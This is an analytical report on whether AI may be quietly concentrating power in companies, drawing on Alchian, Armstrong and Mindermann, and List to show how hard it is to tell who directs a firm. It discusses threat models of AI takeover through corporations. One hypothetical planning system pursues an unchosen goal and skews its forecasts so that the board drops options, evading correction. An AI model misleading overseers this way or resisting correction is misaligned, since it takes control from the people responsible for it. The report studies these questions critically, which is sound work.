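# Whether AI is already concentrating power in existing companies, and how to tell a capable AI from a successful company

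## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, set prices, place advertisements and plan work. A company that does this better than its rivals may take their customers, and so gain money, data and political influence. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer organisations or people hold a growing share of control over resources or of influence over public decisions. People who study the risks of advanced AI have also raised the possibility that, if software took over enough of a company's decisions, the company could stop serving the aims of its owners and managers while still looking like any other thriving firm from outside.

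In its boldest form, the claim is that a commercial AI may already be gaining power without outsiders recognizing it, because a clever, driven AI is hard to tell apart from a successful corporate giant. In this scenario, the AI becomes so good at increasing its company's control of resources that outsiders take it for a powerful company whose goals have little to do with what its customers want. When groups of people try to fight it, it lobbies and advertises so well that it ends up with more power than before. Many people help it, some unwittingly, because they expect to benefit. Nobody proclaims a new ruler, since the system has no use for status.

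*Believable near term AI disaster*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, describes how this could happen. Corporations use AI to get better at pursuing their existing goals, which the post assumes are power and long-term cash flow. The AI then discovers additional goals that make the corporation even better at this, and the corporation delegates more and more control until "there's simply no relevant difference between corporate dominance and AI takeover". The AI would never need to hold office, because human labour is the cheapest way to move physical things, and people are easily motivated by what they see of other people, which software can do a good deal to influence.

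Most of that route is ordinary business. It would become a takeover when the AI acquired goals that nobody gave it. The post's writer calls the whole path no stretch but gives no example of that step. A reader objected that corporations plainly don't have complete control of the world, and that they are closer to human values than an AI would be by default. The writer answered that a ban by Amazon, Google and Apple would hurt many people more than a short time in jail, but conceded, "I don't think it's happened yet". In the writer's view, corporations had not shown the competence at extending their control that a true artificial general intelligence (an AI as capable as people in all areas) would have.

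They may have shown a willingness to hand decisions over. An anonymous machine-learning developer, responding to the claim, described doing this at a "data driven company". The developer had until recently been the company's main machine-learning researcher, and the team worked hard to replace human decisions with models wherever it could, at every level of the business. The models made more money, more reliably, for fewer hours of human work. Over several years the company gradually reduced its staff of human decision-makers, and each step was clearly profitable. It was soon spending more on testing and maintaining the models, and on the data pipelines that fed them, than on wages. The developer suspected that many companies were trying to do the same.

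This is a story about one firm, with no name, sector or figures, so nobody can check it, and the witness built the models whose success it describes. It makes it plausible that such a firm can exist and that profit is enough motive to create one. But it isn't evidence of how common such firms are, and the suspicion about other companies is unconfirmed. People decided to replace other people and judged each replacement by a measure they had picked themselves, and nothing in the story involves an AI with aims of its own.

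*Moving from Data-Driven to AI-Driven* (Colson, 2019), a piece on the technical blog of the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, argued that firms should bring AI into the workflows where they make operational decisions, and that "sometimes this means getting us humans out of the way" so that people can work where they contribute most. How far any company has followed this advice is a separate question.

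### Corporations as artificial agents

People suspected that companies behave like artificial minds before current AI existed, and the best-known versions of the idea come from two science fiction writers. In "Invaders from Mars", a December 2010 blog essay excerpted at length on the blog ayjay, Charles Stross described corporations as hive organisms. Their members come and go, and subordinate their own goals to the corporation's goals of growth, profitability and avoiding pain, such as lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. He argued that individuals who cooperate can live well while those who resist are crushed, so that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

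Two responses from the same week are more relevant to this question than the essay itself. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) contrasted the essay with a passage by the economist Paul Krugman about the firms at the centre of the financial crisis, including Lehman and AIG. Krugman saw greedy individuals using corporate forms to enrich themselves, often wrecking the corporation in the process. Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, liked the essay's argument but thought it described capitalism rather than the corporation as such. In Marx's account, capital has to keep expanding, and the capitalist comes to feel that need as a personal aim. Anyone who claims that an AI is steering a large firm therefore has to rule out three explanations that don't involve software: that the organisation itself, the people at the top, or the market is steering it.

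In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, Stross recast the aliens as "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that a company has an implicit goal of generating revenue, whatever it openly makes, and that when sales aren't enough it may try to change its environment through lobbying, bribery and regulatory capture. He also argued that it keeps each employee only as long as they do the job more efficiently than software.

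The same month, BuzzFeed News published Ted Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), about a thought experiment of Elon Musk's in which an AI set to pick strawberries ends civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang argued that such a machine lacks insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. He thought companies lack it too, because capitalism pushes the people in charge to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides.

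Neither Stross nor Chiang thought that software was in charge. Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive soon, and he acknowledged that companies also accommodate "the desire of whoever is currently in the driving seat". Chiang granted that corporations do not operate autonomously. He worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon, companies run by people, which he thought escaped antitrust scrutiny because their dominance did not raise prices for consumers. Both essays support the idea that a firm can pursue a goal its own staff would not defend, and if they are right, it can do so without computers. They leave open whether companies and AI systems are alike in detail.

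### Terms

In this report, *control over resources* means the ability to decide how money, labour, data, computing power, land or energy is used, regardless of who owns it. For example, a fund manager controls other people's savings.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on a goal, and would choose differently if the effects changed. A model that cuts the price of kettles because it predicts this will increase sales, and would leave the price alone if shoppers stopped responding, is an agent in this sense. A rule that takes a tenth off every price each January is not, because it would make the same cut whatever the effect. Agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and a system can have very little of it.

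An *objective* is the quantity that people set an algorithm to raise or lower, such as margin, clicks or delivery time. The algorithm's choices can end up tracking a different goal, because training strengthens whatever behaviour coincided with a good score. If kettles sold well in every month of the training data, a model may keep favouring kettles after they stop being profitable.

An *override* occurs when a person reverses or stops a decision that a machine has made or recommended. A manager who never uses their authority to do this has performed no overrides, though the authority may still matter.

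### Three readings, one retailer

The claim that AI is concentrating power in existing firms can mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an online retailer of household goods goes from 5 to 20 percent of national sales in five years and buys two competitors, and the legislature passes a planning rule that lets it build warehouses closer to cities. These facts are all in the newspapers, and they stay the same under all three meanings.

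In *AI-assisted concentration*, people set the aims and make the decisions, and AI makes the firm better at gaining resources. Suppose the retailer's founder wants national reach. Buyers look at a demand forecast before they place an order, and sometimes they ignore it. The finance director picks takeover targets from a list that software has ranked, and the firm's lobbyists draft their letters with a chatbot. For this reading to be true, the retailer's share of resources must have grown, and AI must have contributed to the growth. One sign of that might be that sales rose later in the regions where the tools arrived later. Internal records must also show people making choices, at least occasionally against what the software recommended. If the growth came entirely from cheap loans and the two takeovers, the reading is false and the retailer is an example of concentration without AI. The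 reading is also false if the buyers approve every order unread, because then people are no longer making the decisions.

In that event the retailer may be an example of *delegated concentration*, where AI systems make the decisions that gain resources, while people set the aims and can take the decisions back. A pricing model now changes two million prices a night without anyone's approval. Other models order the stock and assign the warehouse shifts. Management chose margin as the objective and reviews the results once a month. When the board decides it would rather have market share, an engineer changes the objective on Monday and prices fall by Wednesday. An assessor would want to see logs showing that decisions that bring in resources (not the wording of a newsletter) take effect without a person's involvement, and that overrides work when someone tries them. Evidence that staff routinely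 reject or rewrite what the models propose would refute delegation and suggest that the AI is only assisting. An override that fails would also refute delegation, and would be more alarming.

Some firms fall between these cases. The developer's employer was reducing its staff of human decision-makers, and a retailer that did the same might end up with managers who can switch off the pricing model but nobody who can set two million prices by hand. Those managers still have control if the firm would only have a bad quarter without the model, but their control is mostly nominal if switching it off would close the firm, even though the model is doing just what they asked. There is no sharp line here, and an assessor who finds a firm in this condition should say so instead of forcing it into a category.

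In *AI-directed concentration*, the reading that gives the original claim its force, the firm's direction comes from aims in its AI systems that its owners and managers did not choose or cannot correct. Suppose the retailer's planning system learned during training that plans which push more goods through the warehouses usually earn more, and it now favours volume even where volume loses money. It ranks takeovers by the volume they would add, and its forecasts make those takeovers look profitable. When the board asks about a smaller business with better margins, the system projects poor results, so the board drops the idea, believing it has chosen profit.

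Establishing this would take much more evidence than establishing delegation. An investigator would have to find a goal that predicts the firm's choices when volume and profit conflict, then trace that goal to the software and rule out a badly designed bonus scheme, a founder's vanity and pressure from competitors. The investigator would also have to show that attempts at correction failed, or that none began because of what the system reported. The reading is false if the planning system has no part in strategy, if the unexplained goal turns out to be an executive's, or if a new objective lastingly changes the company's course.

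Managers who give a model a poorly chosen objective are still delegating to it, which is not enough to make the claim true. If they tell it to raise clicks and it fills the site with rubbish that people click on, the results may be dreadful, but the model is pursuing what they asked for and they can ask for something else.

Defenders of the AI-directed reading can answer almost any negative finding by saying that a sufficiently capable system would hide the evidence. *Believable near term AI disaster* predicts that people will discover the loss of control only in retrospect. If defenders use this reply against every possible observation, the claim becomes untestable and can't help anyone judge a particular firm. The reply need not go that far. Software can steer a company only through some channel: payments, orders, prices, messages, or the reports that managers rely on. It is therefore fair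 to ask anyone who asserts AI direction which system is steering the company, through which channel, and towards what.

The claim that this "may already be happening" is true if it holds for even one firm, so ruling out one retailer doesn't rule out the others. The answer can also vary within a firm. For example, an AI may set prices that nobody checks while the founder personally decides on takeovers. The claim therefore has to be judged one decision at a time, with the most weight on the decisions that move the most resources.

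### The order of the checks

An assessor first checks whether the firm's share of resources and influence has grown, because if it hasn't, there is nothing for AI to explain. The next step is to establish how much AI contributed to that growth, compared with takeovers, cheap capital or a good product. If AI did contribute, the assessor asks who makes the decisions that matter, to separate assistance from delegation, and then whose aims those decisions serve, since any evidence of AI direction would have to be found there. The assessor then examines political influence, because a firm that can write its own rules can weaken outside correction, whoever is running it. The last step is to inspect the firm's systems from the inside by reading logs, checking what each system has permission to do and trying the overrides. This requires access that outsiders seldom have, and the inspector can use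 the results of the earlier checks to choose which decisions to examine.

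## Why growth and profit do not show who is in charge

Outsiders know a company mostly by its results. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) gave a reason to doubt that ten good years in a row show the work of an unusually good planner. His reason applies equally when the suspected planner is an AI.

### How firms can succeed without a plan

Alchian started from the fact that managers can't see the future. Each plan has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. One plan may earn more on average but also carry a greater risk of ruin, so telling a manager to "maximise profit" doesn't tell them which plan to choose. But a firm's survival depends on whether it makes a profit, not on whether its managers knew how to maximise it or were even trying to. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can succeed even if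 all of them, itself included, perform poorly.

He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while all the cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call their drivers far-sighted. If the petrol supplies then move to a different road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again. The traffic seems to adapt, although no driver has changed course.

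A population of firms can also seem to adapt even if no individual firm does. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that it hasn't changed its staffing. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses less labour relative to capital than the average firm did before, which is what an economist would expect if all the firms had responded deliberately.

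Long success doesn't rule out luck either. Alchian used the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the scores are level again. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that nobody can infer anything from the fact that a firm has lasted a hundred years without knowing how many firms started out and how large and risky their bets were.

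People who suspect that a driven AI is running a company tend to look first at the most successful companies. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful and well informed. The top of any ranking by success will therefore include many companies whose bold bets succeeded, and a series of bold bets looks a lot like drive from outside.

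Alchian accepted that people in firms have purposes. He thought that they copy the markups and accounting ratios of successful firms, and that some innovate by accident because they copy badly. The economist Sidney Winter argued that selection can explain only so much, because it needs some mechanism by which successful behaviour persists and spreads, and because it is weak where competition is weak. A dominant firm with few rivals faces weak competition, so it can pursue an odd goal for years, whether the goal comes from a founder or a piece of software, and its accounts may look healthy throughout.

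Economists have never agreed on what the article implies about motives. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of its origins, notes that evolutionary economists admire it and that mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014) combine the two views in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*: firms can't actually maximise profit, but markets favour those that fit their surroundings, so economists can model firms as if they did. This is a good way to predict prices, but it gives no reason to believe that anything inside the firm is maximising profit.

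### Why the same acts fit different goals

Suppose an assessor has ruled out luck and is sure that somebody or something is choosing the purchases of the retailer from the earlier example. The assessor would still find it hard to tell from the purchases what the chooser wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what an agent wants. They were studying how machines could learn what people want by watching them, and they split a person's behaviour into two hidden parts. The *reward function*, R, gives a score to each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns those scores into actions, and includes the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together fit the observed behaviour, π, if p(R) = π.

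For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are. For example, if the retailer can either buy a rival or pass, and it buys, at least three explanations fit that choice.

| Score for buying | Score for passing | How the firm decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
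| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Buys |
| 0 | 0 | Buys whatever the scores are | Buys |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Buys |

On the first account, the firm buys the rival because the founder wants to own it. On the second, the firm habitually buys whatever comes up for sale, and nobody there has a view on whether it should. On the third, the purchase is bad by the firm's own standard, but its way of deciding leads it to buy anyway, perhaps because the bankers advising on the deal collect a fee only if it goes through.

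Watching the retailer for longer doesn't show which account is right, because if it buys twenty rivals, all three accounts fit all twenty purchases. In Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, the ambiguity remained even when the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest account would not reliably identify the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner together. They showed that, in any reasonable programming language, accounts like the three in the table are among the simplest, since each takes only a few lines to construct from the behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also argued, but did not prove, that an account most people would find sensible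 is probably longer than these, because it has to state how large each human bias is. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that we must share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which we can't have learned from observation alone. Readers of business news assume that executives like money and status, and usually know which deals will bring them more of both. These assumptions work well enough while people run the companies. They would be least reliable for a company controlled by software with an unfamiliar goal, because readers would see its purchases and assume ordinary ambition.

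A company also has more than one possible decision-maker. If the founder wants national reach and the planning system favours volume, both would choose much the same takeovers, so a list of the takeovers can't show which of them made the decisions.

### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing whether a system is an agent by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it fails the test because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. Alchian's drivers are on the right road, but they fail too, because they would have taken the same road even if it had no petrol.

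Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time, so the mouse goes right. An experimenter then changes this to 10 percent and lets the mouse learn the change over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, it was going right because of the cheese. If it keeps going right, either it was not after the cheese or it hasn't noticed the change. To rule out the second possibility, the method requires that whoever is deciding knows about the change.

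A further test separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse adjusts to changes in the ice, but only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter changes the setup so that position no longer affects the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues would conclude that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a way to get it.

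The retailer's profit and sales volume normally rise together, so its record can't show whether its takeovers are meant to increase profit or volume. Suppose a new supply contract pays the retailer a flat fee for certain goods, however much it sells. Selling more of those goods then earns it nothing extra. If the firm still prefers takeovers that would increase their sales, whoever is choosing cares about volume itself.

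Experiments like this don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that an observer needs a normative assumption. Kenton and colleagues can prove that their procedure identifies the right agents only by making such an assumption, namely that every agent does the best it can for its own goal in every situation. In the table above, changing the consequences would expose the firm that buys out of habit, because it would keep buying when buying no longer paid. But the experiment wouldn't rule out the firm that wants the opposite and always chooses badly, which only the assumption excludes.

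The method has other limits that matter for companies. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot who shared a goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. If managers and software both work toward higher margins, the method could confirm that the firm pursues margin without showing which of them is pursuing it. The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out a decision, the method treats that decision's direct effects as decisions. An investigator who leaves out the planning software could therefore credit the decision to a manager who signs whatever the software recommends.

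It can also be hard to say where an agent stops. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent on this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have adapted, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement (repeated reward for good results), whose behaviour stays fixed once training ends. So the agent that sets the retailer's prices may be the pricing model plus the team that retrains it every month. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model of the situation has extra variables for its rules, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. It proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes or no.

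Few outsiders can run experiments on a company, but they can sometimes learn from events instead. A court ruling, a new tax or a change of owner changes the consequences of a firm's actions, and an outsider can watch how the firm responds. The most informative events, which can include a board vote, change what the people in charge want without changing the other goal the firm is suspected of pursuing.

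### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much such an event is worth. The assessor begins with prior odds, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The claim here is that the retailer is AI-directed. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

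Suppose the assessor's prior odds that an AI directs the retailer are 1 to 99, a probability of 1 percent. The retailer's sales then double. If 12 percent of AI-directed firms and 10 percent of other firms would double their sales over the same period, the likelihood ratio is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. The odds become 1.2 to 99, and the probability becomes 1.2 ÷ 100.2, or about 1.2 percent, so the assessor has learned almost nothing about who is in charge.

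Next, the board votes down the purchase of a competitor, but the firm's staff keep negotiating and the firm pays a deposit. Suppose 5 percent of AI-directed firms would at some point defy their board like this, and only 0.1 percent of others. The likelihood ratio is 50, and the odds are now 1.2 × 50 = 60 to 99. The probability is 60 ÷ 159, about 38 percent. If sales had never doubled, the probability would be about 34 percent, so nearly all of the change comes from the defied vote.

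Even so, the claim is still more likely false than true. The ratio of 50 also depends heavily on how rare such defiance is among ordinary firms. An ordinary firm might carry on after a vote like this because its chief executive distrusts the directors' judgment, or because it signed a contract it can't escape. If 1 percent of ordinary firms would do so, instead of 0.1 percent, the ratio falls to 5 and the final probability to under 6 percent. Evidence that the chief executive opposed the deal and that no contract required it would support the claim more than any amount of further growth.

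Weak evidence can add up if the observations are independent. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply the odds by about 6. But a firm's sales, profit, share price and market share usually rise together for the same reason, so an assessor who multiplies them all in counts one success four times. The assessor also has to account for why they chose the firm. If they picked it because its sales had doubled, the prior should be the share of AI-directed firms among companies whose sales double, and they can't count the doubling again.

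### Where the prior comes from

The doubled sales and the defied vote together raise the probability that an AI is running the retailer to about 6 percent if the prior was 1 in 1,000, and to 87 percent if it was 1 in 10. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened at the retailer and still disagree about whether an AI is running it.

Ideally, the prior probability that a firm is AI-directed would be the share of AI-directed firms among those inspected closely enough to tell. Few outsiders could work out that share. A sceptic will set the prior very low because there are no known examples. If a capable system would hide its control, the lack of examples is weaker evidence against such firms, but this is not a reason to think they exist.

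One way to test a prior is to apply it to many companies. Someone who gives each of 1,000 large companies a 1 percent chance of being AI-directed should expect about ten AI-directed companies among them. Many people would find that number absurdly high, and those who do should lower their prior before looking at any one firm.

Breaking the prior into parts may help more. The retailer is AI-directed only if it has a system with real influence over strategic decisions, that system has acquired a goal nobody chose, and attempts to correct it fail or never begin. If the probability of the first is one half, the second one fifth given the first, and the third one tenth given both, the prior is 1 in 100. These numbers are also invented. People who dispute the prior usually dispute one of the parts. The machine-learning developer who helped replace his employer's human decision-makers would probably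 raise the first probability, but his story gives no reason to change the other two. Someone who thinks training often produces goals its designers didn't intend would raise the second. An engineer who has often switched off a faulty model without trouble would lower the third. If no system influences the firm's strategy, the first probability is close to zero and so is the prior, however fast the firm grows.

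### Dyson's signs of a hidden AI

In *Turing's Cathedral*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2005) proposed some signs by which people might recognise an AI that did not reveal itself. He had just visited Google at the invitation of some of its engineers, and he compared the place to a cathedral under construction. One of his hosts, he reported, said of the company's book-scanning project, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson thought Google did not have such an AI yet.

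He did not expect an AI to announce itself, because that might start a movement to switch it off. He thought the possible signs were an unusual accumulation of wealth, an endless demand for data, storage and processing, and a determined effort to secure its own uninterrupted power supply. But he suspected the real sign would be a circle of cheerful, contented, well-fed people around the AI. He called all this "a non-testable hypothesis, for now".

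Ordinary technology firms show most of these signs for business reasons. A search company can add users faster than it adds staff, so it can become very rich very quickly. Dyson himself said that Google was making a map of the digital world, and that merchants had known since the sixteenth century that whoever keeps the maps can make a fortune. Making that map requires data and storage. Anyone who runs a large data centre also wants uninterrupted power, because an outage stops the business.

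The first three signs share a more general problem. Kenton and colleagues mention the old worry that AI systems with quite different goals may all seek resources, because resources help with nearly any goal. The same applies to people. A founder who wants fame, a board that wants dividends and an AI system with a stranger goal would all start by acquiring money and computing power, so these signs have likelihood ratios close to 1.

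Contented staff may be the weakest of these signs, although Dyson gave it the most weight. Companies that compete for engineers pay them well, feed them and give them shares. Dyson also quoted a friend who visited Google shortly before it sold shares to the public and found it so overwhelmingly cosy that he suspected evil in the dark corners. If happy staff seem sinister, and miserable staff probably would have too, then the staff's mood isn't evidence either way.

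More specific signs would be stronger evidence. An assessor could look for income that accountants can't trace to any customer or investment, large stores of data that no product or research project uses, or a power supply that the firm's own managers can't turn off. Each would be surprising in an ordinary company. But fraud could explain the first and bad management the second, so the assessor would have to rule those out before blaming an AI.

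### Cover stories for an AI-run Google

The argument that outsiders could not recognise an AI-run company came up in a LessWrong discussion. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research organisation, asked for plausible ways an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources. One commenter suggested that an AI in control of a company like Google could buy many of the world's battle-robot makers, or invest heavily in human bioengineering, without giving a specific reason, even though these purchases would have almost nothing to do with the company's core business. The commenter thought, based on press coverage of Google's investments, that many people would work hard at "inventing plausible cover stories for the AI". Another participant said this raised interesting questions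 about who, or what, was really running Google.

The commenter is probably right that reporters and analysts can find a reason for almost any purchase. If so, they would offer explanations whether people or an AI ran the company, so the explanations are not evidence for either. The odd purchases are only weak evidence of an AI in charge, because rich companies run by people also buy things that have little to do with their main business, sometimes because the founder likes them. The argument removes one reason for thinking that people run Google, but it barely changes the prior probability that an AI does.

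An outsider can test a company's stated reason for a decision by watching what the company does when that reason no longer applies. This is better than judging whether the reason sounds plausible. Suppose the company says it is buying a robot maker to automate its warehouses, and a cheaper conveyor system then makes the robots unnecessary. If the stated reason was true, the company should lose interest. If it goes ahead and gives a new reason, the first was probably false, although that alone doesn't tell us whether the real reason was a person's or a machine's.

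Other participants had more basic objections. One asked whether people would let a single corporation control a significant share of the world's resources, and how it would get around the laws against monopoly. They also pointed out that the US government spent more in a year than the ten largest companies were worth combined. That stopped being true long ago as share prices rose, but governments can still pass and enforce laws.

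Someone who claimed that Google controlled "a very large proportion of the world's computing resources" later conceded that the claim was vague and overstated. A critic estimated that even if Google spent every dollar it had on chips, it might be able to buy only 15 percent of the world's supply. Another estimate was that Google had 2 to 3 percent of the world's servers, perhaps 4, and very probably less than 10. The critic added that most calculations won't run on a million machines scattered across the globe. These were amateur estimates based on 2013 revenue figures, so they can't be used to judge present shares.

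The objection most relevant to who is in charge was that an AI chief executive might have only the authority that goes with the job. It could negotiate a merger, but if it hired scientists and told them to start mass-producing nerve gas, they would refuse. The original suggestion survives this objection because it requires only purchases, which companies make all the time. But the AI would depend on people continuing to accept its orders as ordinary business. It could keep buying robot makers as long as the board approved, and outsiders couldn't tell its purchases from a human executive's until the board said no.

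## How a large company differs from a capable AI

A company's purchases may look the same whether people or software chose them, but other signs might differ, such as how quickly the company reacts to a new problem or what happens when its employees refuse an order. An assessor can use these differences only if a company of people differs from a capable AI, and some scholars have argued that the two are much the same kind of thing.

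### Companies as agents

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with people. Kuipers, a computer scientist, used a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The retailer from the earlier examples meets this definition because it receives sales figures and complaints, and acts by signing contracts and spending money. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but Kuipers thought that most of a company's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members.

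Kuipers accepted that nobody can really distinguish a tiny company from its founders, but he argued that a large company is a separate agent. His evidence was that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. This shows that Apple was not Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers and directors who won the argument with him. Kuipers granted that one could describe the firing as politics among senior managers, but he thought this politics was also how the company made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does.

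A company can outlive all its members. Kuipers thought that competition gives companies a drive to survive, which a robot might lack because people design it. Alchian's argument about selection is a reason for caution, since old firms could all guard their wealth even if nothing in them aimed at survival.

Kuipers also thought a company has no conscience or imagination of its own and depends on its members for both. He briefly considered a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders, which would have nobody to supply a conscience.

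The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed the idea of a *group agent*, an organisation whose decisions form a pattern of goals and beliefs that may differ from those of any member. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. A firm does this when it believes a rival is for sale, wants a larger market share and makes an offer. List suggests that we can think of group agents as AI systems with social rather than electronic hardware.

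List argues that "the retailer wants to grow" can be more than shorthand for what its directors want. He argues that social scientists can't make sense of how firms and states behave without treating them as agents, and that if our best explanations need a property, we have provisional grounds for believing in it. A random crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify as an agent, because treating it as one explains nothing. The case for firms isn't as clear as List suggests, because some of what looks like corporate choice can also result from selection. Voting gives a better reason to think that a group's views can differ from those of its members.

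### How a board can buy a company that no director wants

Suppose the retailer's three directors are considering whether to buy a rival. They all agree that the retailer should buy it if and only if the price is fair, the competition authority will allow the deal and the warehouses can handle the extra orders.

| Question | Director A | Director B | Director C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price fair? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
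| Will the authority allow the deal? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the warehouses cope? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should the retailer buy? | No | No | No | No |

Each director's views are consistent, because each sees one fatal problem and opposes the purchase. But they see different problems, so a majority thinks the price is fair, a majority thinks the authority will agree, and a majority thinks the warehouses can cope. Taken together, the majority views are that every condition is met and that the retailer still shouldn't buy, which contradicts the rule all the directors accept.

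The board can avoid contradicting itself only if it settles at least one question by something other than a majority vote. If it votes only on the three conditions and then applies the rule, it will buy a company that every director thinks it should not buy. Something similar can happen in a large firm if finance, legal and operations each approve their own part of a deal, and the deal goes ahead once all three have signed.

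The board's decision still depends entirely on its members' opinions and its voting procedure. But as List explains, a group's view on a question generally isn't determined by its members' views on that same question. Someone who knew only that all three directors opposed the purchase could not work out what the board would do.

The voting procedure is enough to explain why the deal passed despite these directors' opposition. But an investigator who interviewed them privately might conclude that a hidden planner had overruled them, because each would truthfully say they had opposed the deal. Before treating an unwanted decision as a sign of AI direction, an assessor should therefore read the minutes and check whether combining the same opinions differently would have reversed it.

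List also points out that a group agent can't act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once people have designed it and switched it on, may run with little or no human input. This difference could help an assessor. If enough of the retailer's staff refuse to work on a takeover, it won't happen, but a planning system that can make payments and send messages might not need staff to carry one out.

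A quarrelling board shows that people in the firm care about its direction, but not that the firm lacks a settled goal of its own. The members of a group agent may fight over its direction for years, and List argues that the group is still an agent as long as treating it as one explains what it does.

### What a company can't gain by hiring more people

Stross called companies very slow AIs, and slowness is one of several limits that come from relying on people. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his three forms of intelligence far above the human level. A *speed superintelligence* does what a person does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller intellects and is especially good at work with parts that can be done at the same time. A *quality superintelligence*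 can do intellectual work that people can't in practice, somewhat as people can do work that other animals can't.

Companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. Bostrom, however, reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

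There is also a limit to how much adding people helps in games of strategy. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of people from around the world who chose their moves together over the internet. If Microsoft had needed to win a game of Go in 2010, it could have hired the strongest player available, but it probably couldn't have played much better than that player. Boeing, by contrast, can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because one engineer can work on the wing while another works on the engine.

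Adding people helps less with ideas that can't be divided among them. Suppose each employee suggests one strategy and the firm uses the best. Suppose also that the quality of each suggestion is independent of the others and normally distributed, with an invented mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20. The best of 10 suggestions then has an average quality of about 131, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

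A large company does worse than it would if its employees' suggestions were independent and it always recognised the best one. Colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and good ideas can be mistaken for bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be very strong. If a junior member of a Go-playing committee had suggested it, the senior members would probably have rejected it.

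Extra people don't always make a company faster. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers in about a tenth of the time by splitting the list, but they can't do this with a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react immediately, but no faster than any other person could. The company's own intelligence went into hiring that employee and setting up the procedures, perhaps over months or years.

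The components of a digital mind could run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to the same guide. The whole system wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, since it may need many more steps to reach an answer, but it could still reach a speed that a company can't match by hiring more people.

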